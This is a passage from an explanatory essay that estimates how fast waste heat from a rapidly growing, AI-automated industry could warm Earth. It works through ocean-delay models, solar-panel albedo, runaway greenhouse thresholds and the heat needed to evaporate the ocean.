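- They take the planet's effective heat capacity to be 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree. With 0.3 degrees left before warming reaches 1.5 degrees, Earth can take up another 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
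- They put Earth's energy imbalance at 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
- They divide the first result by the second and get 6.5 years.

The threshold is therefore 1.5 degrees above preindustrial temperatures, the more ambitious goal of the Paris climate agreement. Earth may well pass it in 6.5 years or sooner, since the surface in 2025 was already within about 0.1 degrees of it. Passing it would raise the risk of lasting damage, for example to coral reefs and ice sheets. Zhu and Zhu predict an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem at that point, but their calculation does not support this. The heat-stress threshold of 12 degrees is eight times as high.

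Their heat capacity is also hard to interpret. They attribute it to the ocean's mixed layer, but it equals that of about 320 metres of seawater, several times the depth of that layer, and is about a twelfth of the whole ocean's. The two-layer model can't be represented by a single heat capacity. Dividing the imbalance by their value gives a warming rate of 0.46 degrees per decade, while the observed rate is a little under 0.3.

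AI has almost no part in this countdown. An imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre is about 690 TW over the whole planet, some 14,000 times the power that data centres used in 2024. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor", but they describe a scenario in which it shortens the countdown to 4 or 5 years. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW during those years, or 10 to 20 times the world's present energy use.

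The problem is an equation that sets the energy imbalance equal to human waste heat, plus AI's heat, minus whatever heat AI saves by making the economy more efficient. It has no term for greenhouse gases, which cause nearly all of the imbalance, so it makes it look as if a more efficient economy could cool the planet simply by wasting less heat. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), a later paper by the same two authors, calculates that all direct human heat equals only 1/36 of the imbalance, and that stopping it entirely would leave the imbalance virtually unchanged. This is correct, and it removes the basis for treating the 6.5 years as a limit on AI.

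The first paper in the series, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), refers to an absolute limit on the heat Earth can shed before its ecosystems collapse, but never gives it a value. In one example, industry crosses the limit when AI manages ten times as much production as people do, but Zhu and Zhu use this ratio only as an illustration. They also suggest that ecosystems could fail abruptly, well before a simple heat calculation would predict. This concern is reasonable, but without a numerical threshold it cannot be used to forecast when ecosystems would fail.

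### Solar power and the colour of the ground

Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for computing. This is nearly right for wind, but solar panels add some heat.

A panel's extra heat depends on albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Suppose the ground has albedo a_g and the panel has albedo a_p. The ground alone would absorb 1 − a_g of the sunlight, and the panel absorbs 1 − a_p. Some of the absorbed energy leaves the panel as electricity, but this becomes heat wherever someone uses it. The planet therefore gains a_g − a_p of the incoming sunlight as extra heat. If the panel converts a share η of the sunlight into electricity, the extra heat per watt of electricity is

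(a_g − a_p)/η

With a_p = 0, η = 1 and Earth's average albedo of 0.3, this gives Balbi and Lingam's lower bound of 0.3 watts of added heat per watt of electricity. A fission or fusion plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts per watt of electricity, ten times as much.

Real panels are less efficient, and the heat they add depends heavily on their surroundings. The table uses typical round values: albedos of 0.4 for bright desert sand, 0.06 for open sea and 0.1 for a panel, and a panel efficiency of 20%.

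| Source of one watt of electricity | Extra heat for the planet |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant, one-third efficient | 3 watts |
| Ordinary panel over bright desert | 1.5 watts |
| Perfect black panel over average ground | 0.3 watts |
| Ordinary panel over open sea | −0.2 watts |

For the same electricity, a solar panel in a bright desert adds half as much heat as a nuclear plant, so it is a much less safe choice than its lack of fuel suggests. The sea already absorbs nearly all the light that reaches it, so a panel there adds almost no heat and may reflect slightly more light than the water did. These differences are somewhat smaller in practice because clouds and air intercept some of the reflected light. More efficient panels would also narrow the gap. At 40% efficiency, a desert panel would add 0.75 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

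If growth continues, solar power only delays the warming. With Balbi and Lingam's factor of 0.3, a solar-powered industry could grow to more than three times the size of a fusion-powered one before releasing the same extra heat. The delay is about 120 years at 1% growth and 8 years at 15%. After that, the supply of sunlight becomes the limit. If black panels captured all the sunlight that reaches Earth, including the share that clouds now reflect, the balance equation gives 27 degrees of warming, and climate feedbacks would add more. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would avoid this limit, but most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth, so it would heat the planet just as fusion does.

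For an industry that stays on Earth, solar panels thus add the least heat to the planet when they are at sea. All of a fusion plant's heat is extra wherever it operates, so floating it on dark water does not reduce the amount it adds.

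## Industry that keeps doubling, against the ocean's delay

The ocean would postpone lethal warming by about 24 years if the heat from industry grew by 2% a year, but by less than three years if that heat doubled every year. Fast growth would also make surface temperature a poor warning, because with yearly doubling the surface would at any moment have warmed by only about a sixth as much as the machines already running would eventually warm it.

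Several researchers think a fully automated industry could double about once a year, far faster than the 15% annual growth behind the 67-year forecast.

### How fast a machine industry could grow

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that once AI systems can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots and other machines would double about once a year, even with today's physical technology. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. They present their work as a rough research note and reach the figure in two ways:

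- US manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its buildings and machinery. If all of that became new buildings and machinery, the stock would double in about two years. Running plants day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise the cost, while cheap AI labour for design and management would lower it. The result is again about a year.

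They expect growth to speed up, because production usually gets cheaper with experience. Judging by other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. Today's 20 TW of energy use would have to grow 340-fold to reach the 6.8 PW that would eventually cause 12 degrees of warming. This would take 8.4 years if energy use doubled every year, but about five if the growth rate also doubled after every three doublings.

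Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. Their main evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that doubling this fast is physically possible. But a fly eats food that other organisms have already made, and it only has to make more flies. A machine industry has to smelt its own metal and build every kind of machine it uses, so the case for doubling in days is much weaker than the case for doubling in a year.

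Davidson and Hadshar expect energy rather than raw materials to set the final limit, and see room for world energy use to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the power came from fusion on Earth, even 1,000-fold growth would produce three times the power needed to eventually cause 12 degrees of warming.

A more detailed estimate uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from them how fast the whole set could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the method, starts from a balance that can be written as

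x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up in making other goods, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that an economy growing at rate g needs. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest g for which the balance holds with no industry's output negative. The table gives the resulting doubling times, with each row adding to the assumptions above it.

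| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock (years) | Doubling time with plants that never stop (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself, so real growth could be faster.

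Full automation is the assumption most open to doubt. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to that work. But that growth would raise energy use to only 400 TW, enough for about 0.7 degrees of final warming. Industry would have to automate nearly all of the remaining tasks before it could overheat the planet.

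Some parts may also run short. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that advanced chips would be the hardest product to double every year, but doubts that this would prevent fast growth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) bases its estimates on how long factories take to build and how much suppliers can deliver, because robots, unlike software, need factories and components.

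Growth in energy use matters more for the climate than growth in the number of robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants need a lot of equipment. If the industry stopped using fossil fuels, output would take closer to two years than one to double. Yearly doubling is therefore best treated as a fast case and two-year doubling as a more cautious one. Both require full automation.

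### The delay under exponential growth

The two-layer model can show how the surface responds to such growth. Suppose that the heating F grows at a steady yearly rate r. After a short start-up period, the temperatures of both layers grow at the same rate, so dT/dt = rT and dT₀/dt = rT₀. The equation for the deep layer becomes C₀rT₀ = γ(T − T₀), which gives

T₀ = γT/(γ + C₀r)

Substituting this into the equation for the upper layer gives the surface warming:

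T = F/(λ + Cr + γC₀r/(γ + C₀r))

Geoffroy and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for heating that rises and falls in a regular cycle.

The three terms in the denominator are the heat flows for each degree of surface warming. λ goes to space, Cr warms the upper layer, and the last term goes into the deep layer. Without the ocean, only λ would remain and the surface would already be at its final temperature, F/λ. With the ocean, industry has to grow further before the surface gets that warm. The time this takes is the ocean's delay:

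delay = (1/r) ln[1 + (Cr + γC₀r/(γ + C₀r))/λ]

If industry doubles every year, its growth rate r is 0.69 per year. With the average parameters from Geoffroy and colleagues, 5.3 watts per square metre per degree then goes into warming the upper layer, 0.7 into the deep layer and 1.1 out to space. The total of 7.1 is 6.4 times the loss to space. Industry needs 2.7 doublings to grow 6.4-fold, so the delay is 2.7 years.

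The table starts from 20 TW, all of it extra heat for the planet, and assumes that the growth rate stays constant.

| Growth of waste heat | Share of final warming visible at the surface | Years until power is enough for 12 degrees | Ocean delay (years) | Years until the surface warms by 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 62% | 291 | 24 | 315 |
| 15% a year | 38% | 39 | 6.5 | 45 |
| Doubling every two years | 25% | 17 | 4.0 | 21 |
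| Doubling every year | 16% | 8.4 | 2.7 | 11 |

If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one took a year, the surface would take about 15 years, instead of 11, to warm by 12 degrees.

The delay shrinks because fast-growing heat stays near the surface. Chtirkova describes this with an "apparent heat capacity", the heat the planet gains for each degree of surface warming. When heating rises by the same amount each year, this capacity starts small and increases as heat moves deeper. When heating rises by the same percentage each year, the capacity soon settles at a constant value, because most of the heat is always recent. In the two-layer model, this value is C + γC₀/(γ + C₀r). It corresponds to about 360 metres of seawater at 2% growth, 130 metres at 15% and 92 metres at yearly doubling, and nearly all the water below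 these depths has practically no effect on surface warming.

Chtirkova's model, a continuous column of water, gives similar delays. Solving its equation for exponentially growing heat, with her mixing strength and the same λ, gives 31 years at 2% growth, 8 years at 15% and 2.6 years at yearly doubling. The choice of model therefore matters at slow growth, where the delay depends on how easily heat reaches deep water, but hardly matters at yearly doubling.

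### Warming that has not yet appeared

The faster industry grows, the fewer years the ocean delays warming, but the more industry grows during that delay. It grows by about 60% at 2% annual growth and more than sixfold if it doubles every year. Surface warming at any given time therefore understates the eventual warming more when growth is faster. By the time an industry that doubles every year used enough power to eventually warm the surface by 12 degrees, its heat would have warmed it by only 1.9 degrees. At 2% annual growth, the surface would already have warmed by 7.4 degrees.

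Because surface temperature follows the same exponential curve as industry, the warming would also double every year, rising from 0.2 to 12 degrees in about six years. Natural variation could hide much of the first 0.2 degrees, since a La Niña can cool the ocean surface by about 0.1 degrees from one year to the next.

Other measurements would give a much earlier warning than surface temperature. With yearly doubling, about 84% of the waste heat would warm the planet and 16% would escape to space. By the time the surface had warmed by 2 degrees, Earth's energy imbalance would have risen by about 12 watts per square metre, more than ten times its recent average. Satellites and ocean floats would detect this easily. Energy statistics would be simpler still, since anyone who knew the industry's total power could calculate the final warming. The danger is that governments might wait for the surface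 temperature to rise before acting.

### What happens when growth stops

The surface would keep warming even after the industry stopped growing. Suppose an industry that had doubled every year stopped expanding once its heat had warmed the surface by 2 degrees, but kept all its machines running. The two-layer model gives about 7 degrees of warming ten years later, 8 degrees after twenty years and 13 degrees eventually. To hold the surface at 2 degrees, the industry would have to shut down about three-quarters of its capacity immediately, and more later as the deep ocean warmed. If it had been growing by 2% a year instead, shutting down 9% would be enough at first.

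A complete shutdown would cool the surface much faster. If an industry that doubled every year switched off when the warming reached 12 degrees, half of that warming would be gone in about three years, and less than 2 degrees would remain after eight. The last part would fade over centuries because the deep ocean would keep returning its heat, as Held and colleagues found in their switch-off experiments. This last part would be about 1.3 degrees after growth of 2% a year, but only 0.2 degrees after yearly doubling, because the deep ocean would have had almost no time to warm.

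People would still have to survive several years of dangerous heat, and they would need power for cooling. Supplying that power need not prevent a shutdown. If the industry doubled every year, it would be using about 44 PW when the surface passed 12 degrees. It could cut that by 99.9% and still produce twice as much power as the world uses today.

Carbon dioxide, by contrast, keeps trapping heat long after the fire that produced it has gone out. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira compared this trapped heat with the heat of the fire itself in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (2015). According to AGU's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months* (2015), they found that the carbon dioxide from burning coal takes 34 days to trap as much heat as the burning released, compared with 45 days for oil and 59 for natural gas. Over the thousands of years that the gas stays in the air,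 it traps more than 100,000 times the heat of the fire.

After a coal plant has run continuously for 95 days, its accumulated carbon dioxide heats the planet faster than the plant's own heat does. Zhang and Caldeira estimate that the heat from burning fossil fuels worldwide equals 1.71% of the heating from carbon dioxide left in the air by past burning. Shutting down a coal-powered industry would therefore end only a small part of its heating at once, whereas shutting down a fusion-powered one would end nearly all of it.

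### Freitas's heat limit on self-replicating machines

The idea that heat could limit self-replicating machines is older than the current debate about AI. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimated that human technology could safely release at most about 1 PW of heat. That is 100 kW per person for ten billion people. With the feedback parameter used here, 1 PW would eventually warm the surface by about 1.8 degrees. An industry that started at 20 TW and doubled every year would reach this limit in under six years.

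In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) imagined much faster growth, in which microscopic robots turn living matter into more robots. If each robot copied itself every 100 seconds, and nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of a single robot could consume the world's living matter in about two hours.

This would release enough heat to cause extreme warming. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 million joules. Converting all living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, into robots would therefore release 5 × 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 10 PW, enough to warm the planet by 4 degrees in his energy balance. Releasing the same heat in 12 days would bring the surface to the boiling point of water.

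Robots that stayed below a chosen temperature could not keep growing exponentially. Their total power would be capped, so they could add only a fixed mass each day, and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. For a limit of 300 K (27 °C), Freitas found that exponential growth would end when the robots reached only 0.001% of the mass of living things. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months. An industry with a legal cap on its heat would face the same restriction, unless it could use less energy per unit of output.

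Freitas's formula leaves out heat storage, but he did consider the ocean. Burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the planet by only about 0.01 degrees if it spread evenly through the sea and the top kilometre of land. He didn't expect it to spread that way, because the robots would be where their food is, nearly all of it on land, and the heat would build up around them. The two-layer model assumes that heat reaches the upper ocean but not the whole ocean. In that model, 10 PW for 20 months warms the surface by a little over 3 degrees, which is close to his figure of 4 because his omissions of ocean heat storage and climate feedbacks nearly cancel.

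McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether waste heat would necessarily limit the robots' spread. Machines could tolerate far more heat than people can, and Freitas himself put the upper limit for sapphire robots at about 2,000 kelvin. He valued the heat partly because it would help authorities detect the robots early. An industry of ordinary factories would be much easier to notice, but it too might keep working in conditions that people could not survive.

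### Where the two-layer model fails

The model predicts dates more reliably than final temperatures. By the time an industry that doubles every year had warmed the surface by 12 degrees, it would be producing 44 PW, for which the formula gives a final warming of 77 degrees. The balance equation with a fixed atmosphere gives only 23 degrees for the same power. Neither figure is credible, because the atmosphere and its feedbacks would change greatly during so much warming. The share of the final warming that has already appeared at the surface is uncertain for the same reason. With yearly doubling, the model puts this share at a sixth, but it would be about a third without any climate feedbacks.

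The date of reaching 12 degrees changes much less. When industry doubles every year, three-quarters of the heat goes into warming the upper layer, so the rate of warming depends mainly on that layer's heat capacity. Leaving out feedbacks moves the date from 11.1 to 11.5 years after the start.

The delay is more sensitive to the deep ocean's behavior when growth is slow. Setting the efficacy factor that Geoffroy tested to 1.3, with the other parameters unchanged, lengthens the delay from 24 to 28 years at 2% growth but leaves it at about 2.7 years at yearly doubling.

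The model also fails, for a different reason, when industry doubles much faster than once a year. The formula gives a delay of six months if industry doubles every month, and eight weeks if it doubles every week. These delays are probably too long, because the formula assumes that heat spreads instantly through the whole upper layer, equivalent to 81 metres of seawater. Held and colleagues describe this layer as the water that the mixed layer reaches over its seasonal cycle, so heat may need much of a year to spread through it. With weekly doubling, most of the heat would have been released in the previous week or two and would still be close to the machines that released it.

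At slower growth rates, too, industrial regions would become lethal sooner than the rest of the planet. The model has a single surface temperature for the whole planet, so it cannot show how much sooner.

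## Evaporating the ocean: when seawater adds to the warming

Warmer seawater gives off more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the ocean strengthens warming as well as delaying it. With enough vapour in the air, Earth reaches a limit on how much heat it can radiate to space. Climate models suggest that roughly 7 to 25 PW of waste heat, about 360 to 1,300 times present energy use, would push the planet past that limit. Evaporating the whole ocean would take far more heat, and the warming would kill people long before the sea was gone.

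### How vapour traps heat

Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so 12 degrees would roughly double the amount. Vapour absorbs infrared radiation from the surface and sends part of it back down. The part that escapes upwards comes from air colder than the surface, so the planet loses less heat at the same surface temperature (Barnes, Mullins and colleagues, *Tidal Venuses*, 2012).

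The two-layer model already includes this feedback, which raises the temperature at which Earth settles. The feedback alone does not make warming unstoppable, because Earth still sheds more heat with each extra degree.

A runaway greenhouse works differently, as Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain:

1. As the surface warms, vapour becomes a main ingredient of the air. With the surface at 47 °C, it would make up about a tenth of the air near the ground.
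2. Today much of the surface's heat escapes at wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres, which vapour absorbs only weakly. Enough vapour closes this window too. Heat then leaves only from a layer high up, where little vapour remains above to block it.
3. In air that is mostly steam, the pressure at each height determines the temperature, because cooler steam would condense. The radiating layer always has about the same mass of steam above it, so its pressure and temperature stay the same.
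4. Further warming adds steam at the bottom and leaves the radiating layer unchanged. The surface gets hotter, but the planet sheds no more heat.

This ceiling is the Simpson–Nakajima limit. G. C. Simpson found it in a model in 1927, when it seemed a paradox, and Nakajima and colleagues explained the physics in 1992. If Earth takes in more heat than the limit allows it to radiate, the surface warms until the ocean has evaporated and the ground reaches about 1,400 kelvin. Ground that hot radiates strongly at about 4 micrometres, where steam absorbs less, so the planet can again radiate as much heat as it takes in. By then the atmosphere would be about 500 kilometres thicker, according to *The runaway greenhouse radius inflation effect* (2019).

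### The moist greenhouse

In a moist greenhouse, unlike a runaway, Earth still loses as much heat as it receives. Air normally gets colder with height up to the tropopause, the lower boundary of the stratosphere. Most rising vapour condenses or freezes on the way, and this "cold trap" keeps the stratosphere dry. On a warmer Earth the tropopause is higher, where the air is thinner, and vapour makes up a larger share of the air that passes through it. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that warming the surface from 17 to 37 °C would multiply the proportion of vapour in the stratosphere by 2.7, and warming it from 17 to 57 °C would multiply it by 21. Ultraviolet light splits this water, and the hydrogen escapes to space.

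A moist greenhouse requires only a hot surface, which greenhouse gases alone could produce. Goldblatt and Watson cite calculations that this would take more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, over 20 times the present level.

Models disagree about how hot the surface has to be for the transition to occur. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) compares models, several of which place it at about 77 °C. This is 62 degrees of warming, well above the 42 degrees that Balbi and Lingam adopted. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) cites studies in which it might begin at only 27 to 29 °C. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) found no such transition, because the stratosphere in its model stayed too cold and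 dry for much water to escape.

This disagreement matters little for a growing industry, because the heat would make Earth uninhabitable long before the loss of water would. In one of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, with 20% more sunlight than today, the whole ocean would take about 3 billion years to escape to space.

### Modelled thresholds for a runaway

For decades the standard value of the ceiling was 310 watts per square metre, from a calculation James Kasting published in 1988. In their 1993 study of habitable zones, Kasting and colleagues also used the onset of a runaway greenhouse to mark how close a planet can orbit its star and still keep an ocean. The moist-greenhouse threshold comes from the same study.

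Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, recalculated the ceiling for a single column of cloudless air. They calculated absorption at much finer wavelength resolution and used newer data that include many weak absorption lines of water. The ceiling fell to 282 watts per square metre. Other models of pure steam give 293 and 276, according to *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025).

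A single-column model cannot represent winds or the uneven spread of moisture. Leconte and colleagues therefore used a three-dimensional climate model and raised the sunlight in steps until the planet could no longer balance its heat, at a global average of about 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 today. Air that rises in the tropics loses its moisture as rain and sinks, dry, over the subtropics. Heat escapes easily through this dry air, so these regions can emit more than the limit for saturated air. Clouds had the opposite effect because they formed higher up as the planet warmed, where they trapped more heat relative to the sunlight they reflected.

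Dry air has a fairly large effect. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds from snowball to moist or runaway* (2018) compares one-dimensional and three-dimensional versions of the same model, which give thresholds of about 1,420 and 1,500 watts per square metre of direct sunlight, respectively. The present value is 1,360.

Three-dimensional models still differ on how much extra sunlight the climate can take before it becomes unstable. Eric Wolf and Brian Toon's 2015 simulations, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf review, remained stable up to 21% more sunlight than today, about twice the margin that Leconte and colleagues found. Their model forms more and thicker clouds, which reflect sunlight, and has a drier stratosphere. No planet with a hot, steamy atmosphere is close enough to test which model is right.

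### How much industry would cross the threshold

The source of the heat hardly matters. Barnes and colleagues count sunlight, asteroid impacts and tidal heating (friction inside a planet as its star's gravity repeatedly flexes it) towards the same limit. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) applies this idea to 143 rocky planets around other stars. On two of them, TOI-6716 b and TOI-912 b, tidal heat alone may exceed 295 watts per square metre. Industrial waste heat would act in much the same way, although it would not be spread over the globe as sunlight is.

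The simplest estimate subtracts the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre, from a ceiling of 282 to 300. The gap of 42 to 60 watts per square metre equals 21 to 31 PW, or about 1,100 to 1,500 times present energy use.

This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that Earth would keep absorbing the same amount of sunlight. A warmer planet would absorb more, since it has less ice to reflect sunlight and more water vapour to absorb it. Models that raise the sunlight step by step include these changes. With 30% of sunlight reflected, each extra 1% of sunlight adds about 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1.2 PW across the whole Earth, which gives the following conversions. Kane and Miles adopt the one-dimensional threshold of 6%.

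| Model | Margin above present conditions | Equivalent waste heat | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 6% more sunlight | 7 PW | 360 |
| Three-dimensional, Leconte and colleagues | 10% more sunlight | 12 PW | 600 |
| One-dimensional with dry air and reflective cloud, Goldblatt and colleagues | 24 watts per square metre | 12 PW | 600 |
| Three-dimensional, Wolf and Toon | 21% more sunlight | 25 PW | 1,300 |

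The margin of 24 watts per square metre is the most direct of these measures. It is the largest amount by which the modelled planet's heat loss can exceed the sunlight it absorbs as it warms, and therefore the most extra heat it can shed. This figure assumes the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level. More carbon dioxide shrinks the margin, so a world that had burned much of its fossil fuel would have less room for a fusion-powered industry. The margin falls to 18 watts per square metre (9 PW) in a high-emissions scenario for 2100 and to 8 (4 PW) in a more extreme one, and it disappears at 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

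Waste heat is also a more straightforward trigger for a runaway than carbon dioxide, because it adds to the total heat that Earth has to shed. Adding carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter, but once the temperature has settled, Earth still sheds only as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun, which is well below the ceiling. Goldblatt and Watson therefore think greenhouse gases are unlikely to start a full runaway, but they do not rule it out, because they regard clouds and humidity in very hot air as poorly understood.

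The two-layer model gives an implausible final warming of 77 degrees for an industry releasing 44 PW. That power is above every threshold in the table, so if the industry sustained it, the surface temperature would not stabilize while an ocean remained.

### Why the sea would not boil at 100 °C

Water boils when the pressure of its vapour equals the pressure of the air above it. At sea level this happens at 100 °C because atmospheric pressure is about one bar. If the whole surface warmed to 100 °C, evaporation would add another bar of steam, raising the total pressure to two bars and the boiling point to about 120 °C. Warming the sea to 120 °C would add more steam and raise the boiling point again.

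The surface would therefore evaporate without boiling. Goldblatt and Watson point out that liquid water would remain until 374 °C, the critical temperature, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Earth has enough water for this, since the whole ocean as steam would exert 273 bars (Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet, 2023, *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*), more than the critical pressure of about 221 bars.

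Evaporating a layer of water only 10 metres deep would produce one bar of steam. Less than 1% of the ocean would have evaporated by 100 °C, the limit Nachtrieb and Smith chose.

### The energy and the time needed

Warming a kilogram of seawater from 4 to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million. For the ocean's 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. In practice, the pressure would rise as the ocean evaporated, and reaching the critical point would take somewhat less heat, about 2.1 million joules per kilogram. Heating the steam further, towards 1,400 kelvin, could more than double that total.

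The time needed to evaporate the ocean depends on the surplus, which is the heat that arrives beyond what Earth can radiate. The table divides the 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules required by several constant values of the surplus.

| Surplus | Time to evaporate the ocean |
|---|---|
| 20 TW, equal to present energy use | 5.9 million years |
| 6 PW (12 watts per square metre) | 19,000 years |
| 13 PW (25 watts per square metre) | 9,200 years |
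| 121 PW, equal to all absorbed sunlight | 970 years |
| 1,000 PW | 120 years |

The second and third rows come from Chaverot and colleagues, who simulated a runaway in three dimensions past the point where earlier simulations had usually failed. Their main test planet, covered in water and without carbon dioxide, lost its energy balance when sunlight reached 400 watts per square metre. Adding 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide lowered this threshold to 375 watts per square metre. As the sea evaporated, thick cloud raised the share of sunlight reflected from 20% to 45%, but the clouds and vapour also cut the heat escaping to space. The surplus of absorbed sunlight over escaping heat never exceeded about 25 watts per square metre and levelled off near 12.

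Even so, warming that planet by about 80 degrees and evaporating 15 metres of water took more than a century. The researchers then removed the remaining sea to see what would happen once the water ran out. Without evaporation to cool it, the surface warmed by about 400 degrees in a few decades. So even during a runaway, the remaining ocean holds the temperature down.

If industry kept growing, the surplus would grow too. The next table starts from 20 TW and uses 12 PW as the runaway threshold. The last column shows when industry would have released a total of 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules.

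| Growth of waste heat | Years until the surface warms by 12 degrees | Years until power passes 12 PW | Years until total heat could evaporate the ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 315 | 320 | 580 |
| 15% a year | 45 | 43 | 91 |
| Doubling every two years | 21 | 18 | 42 |
| Doubling every year | 11 | 9 | 22 |

The 22 years in the last row is only an arithmetic result. By the end of that period, the industry would be releasing about 160,000 watts per square metre, enough to keep the ground at roughly 1,300 kelvin, the temperature of molten lava. Its factories would fail well before then unless they could operate in that heat.

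At each growth rate, industry passes the runaway threshold at about the time the surface becomes lethal to people. The surface becomes lethal slightly before industry passes the threshold if growth is slow, but after it if growth is fast, because the ocean then delays more of the surface warming.

### Life would end well before the ocean did

The claim that AIs would boil the oceans describes heating far beyond what would make Earth uninhabitable. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* treats an average temperature of 40 °C as uninhabitably hot because most eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, could not complete their life cycles. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use limits of 50 °C for most land plants and 65 °C for all land plants.

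| Global average temperature | Warming | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 12 degrees | Much of the land lethal to people without machines |
| 40 °C | 25 degrees | Too hot for most eukaryotes |
| 50 °C | 35 degrees | Too hot for most land plants |
| 65 °C | 50 degrees | Too hot for all land plants |
| 100 °C | 85 degrees | Less than 1% of the ocean evaporated |
| 374 °C | 359 degrees | No liquid water left |

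Some life near the poles and on high ground would survive beyond these average temperatures, and microbes tolerate far more heat than plants do. The first row is the relevant one for people, who would become unable to live outdoors long before the sea had lost even 1% of its water.

### Whether the change could be reversed

An early shutdown would probably prevent a runaway even if industry had already passed the threshold. The outcome would depend on how hot the surface had become and how much water had evaporated. Chaverot and colleagues reduced the sunlight on a simulated planet whose surface had reached 96 °C. When they cut it from the 400 watts per square metre that had started the runaway to 375, the planet kept warming. When they cut it to 350, the planet cooled and the vapour condensed back into the sea. Earth now receives about 341, so it should recover from a similar state, though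 this is somewhat optimistic because the simulated planet had no carbon dioxide.

A world that shut down its industry at 12 degrees of warming would be nearly 70 degrees cooler than that planet was when it began to recover. But if industry doubled every year instead, it would use up this margin in three to four years, taking the surface from 12 degrees of warming to 96 °C. This estimate includes the heat needed to warm the upper layer and to evaporate about nine metres of water.

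Recovery is much less likely once the whole ocean has become steam. In the cloudless model of Goldblatt and colleagues, a steam atmosphere absorbs 294 watts per square metre of today's sunlight and can emit only 282, so Earth would stay hot even after every machine had stopped. Kasting's older calculation suggested the reverse, with 222 absorbed and 310 emitted.

Clouds could shift this balance in either direction. Turbet, Fauchez and colleagues (2023), in *Water Condensation Zones around Main Sequence Stars*, simulated planets that start hot, with all their water as vapour. In these simulations, clouds gather high on the night side, where they trap heat without reflecting sunlight. For every type of star they tested, an ocean could form only under much weaker light than is needed to evaporate an existing one. Earth's ocean condensed when the Sun was 20 to 30% fainter than it is now.

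Goldblatt and Watson estimate that a planet in a runaway greenhouse needs a few hundred million years to lose an ocean's worth of hydrogen to space, as Venus probably did. Until then, the water would remain, and dimming the sunlight could in principle bring the sea back. In the cloudless model, sunlight would have to fall by more than 4%, and night-side clouds would increase that figure. Goldblatt and Watson describe a scheme to put millions of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun, but it would block only 1.8%.

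## Power stations and data centres cooled by the sea

Coastal power stations have long used seawater for cooling, and a few companies now cool computers with it too. Cooling with seawater takes far less equipment and electricity than cooling with air. It does little to delay global warming, however, because the warmed water passes most of its heat to the air within weeks or months, and very little reaches the deep ocean.

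### Why water cools better than air

A cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 4.1 million joules for each degree it warms. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1,200, so seawater can carry some 3,400 times as much heat in the same volume. To cool a rack of AI servers that gives off 100 kW takes about 8 cubic metres of air a second, or 2.4 litres of water, if the coolant warms by 10 degrees on its way through.

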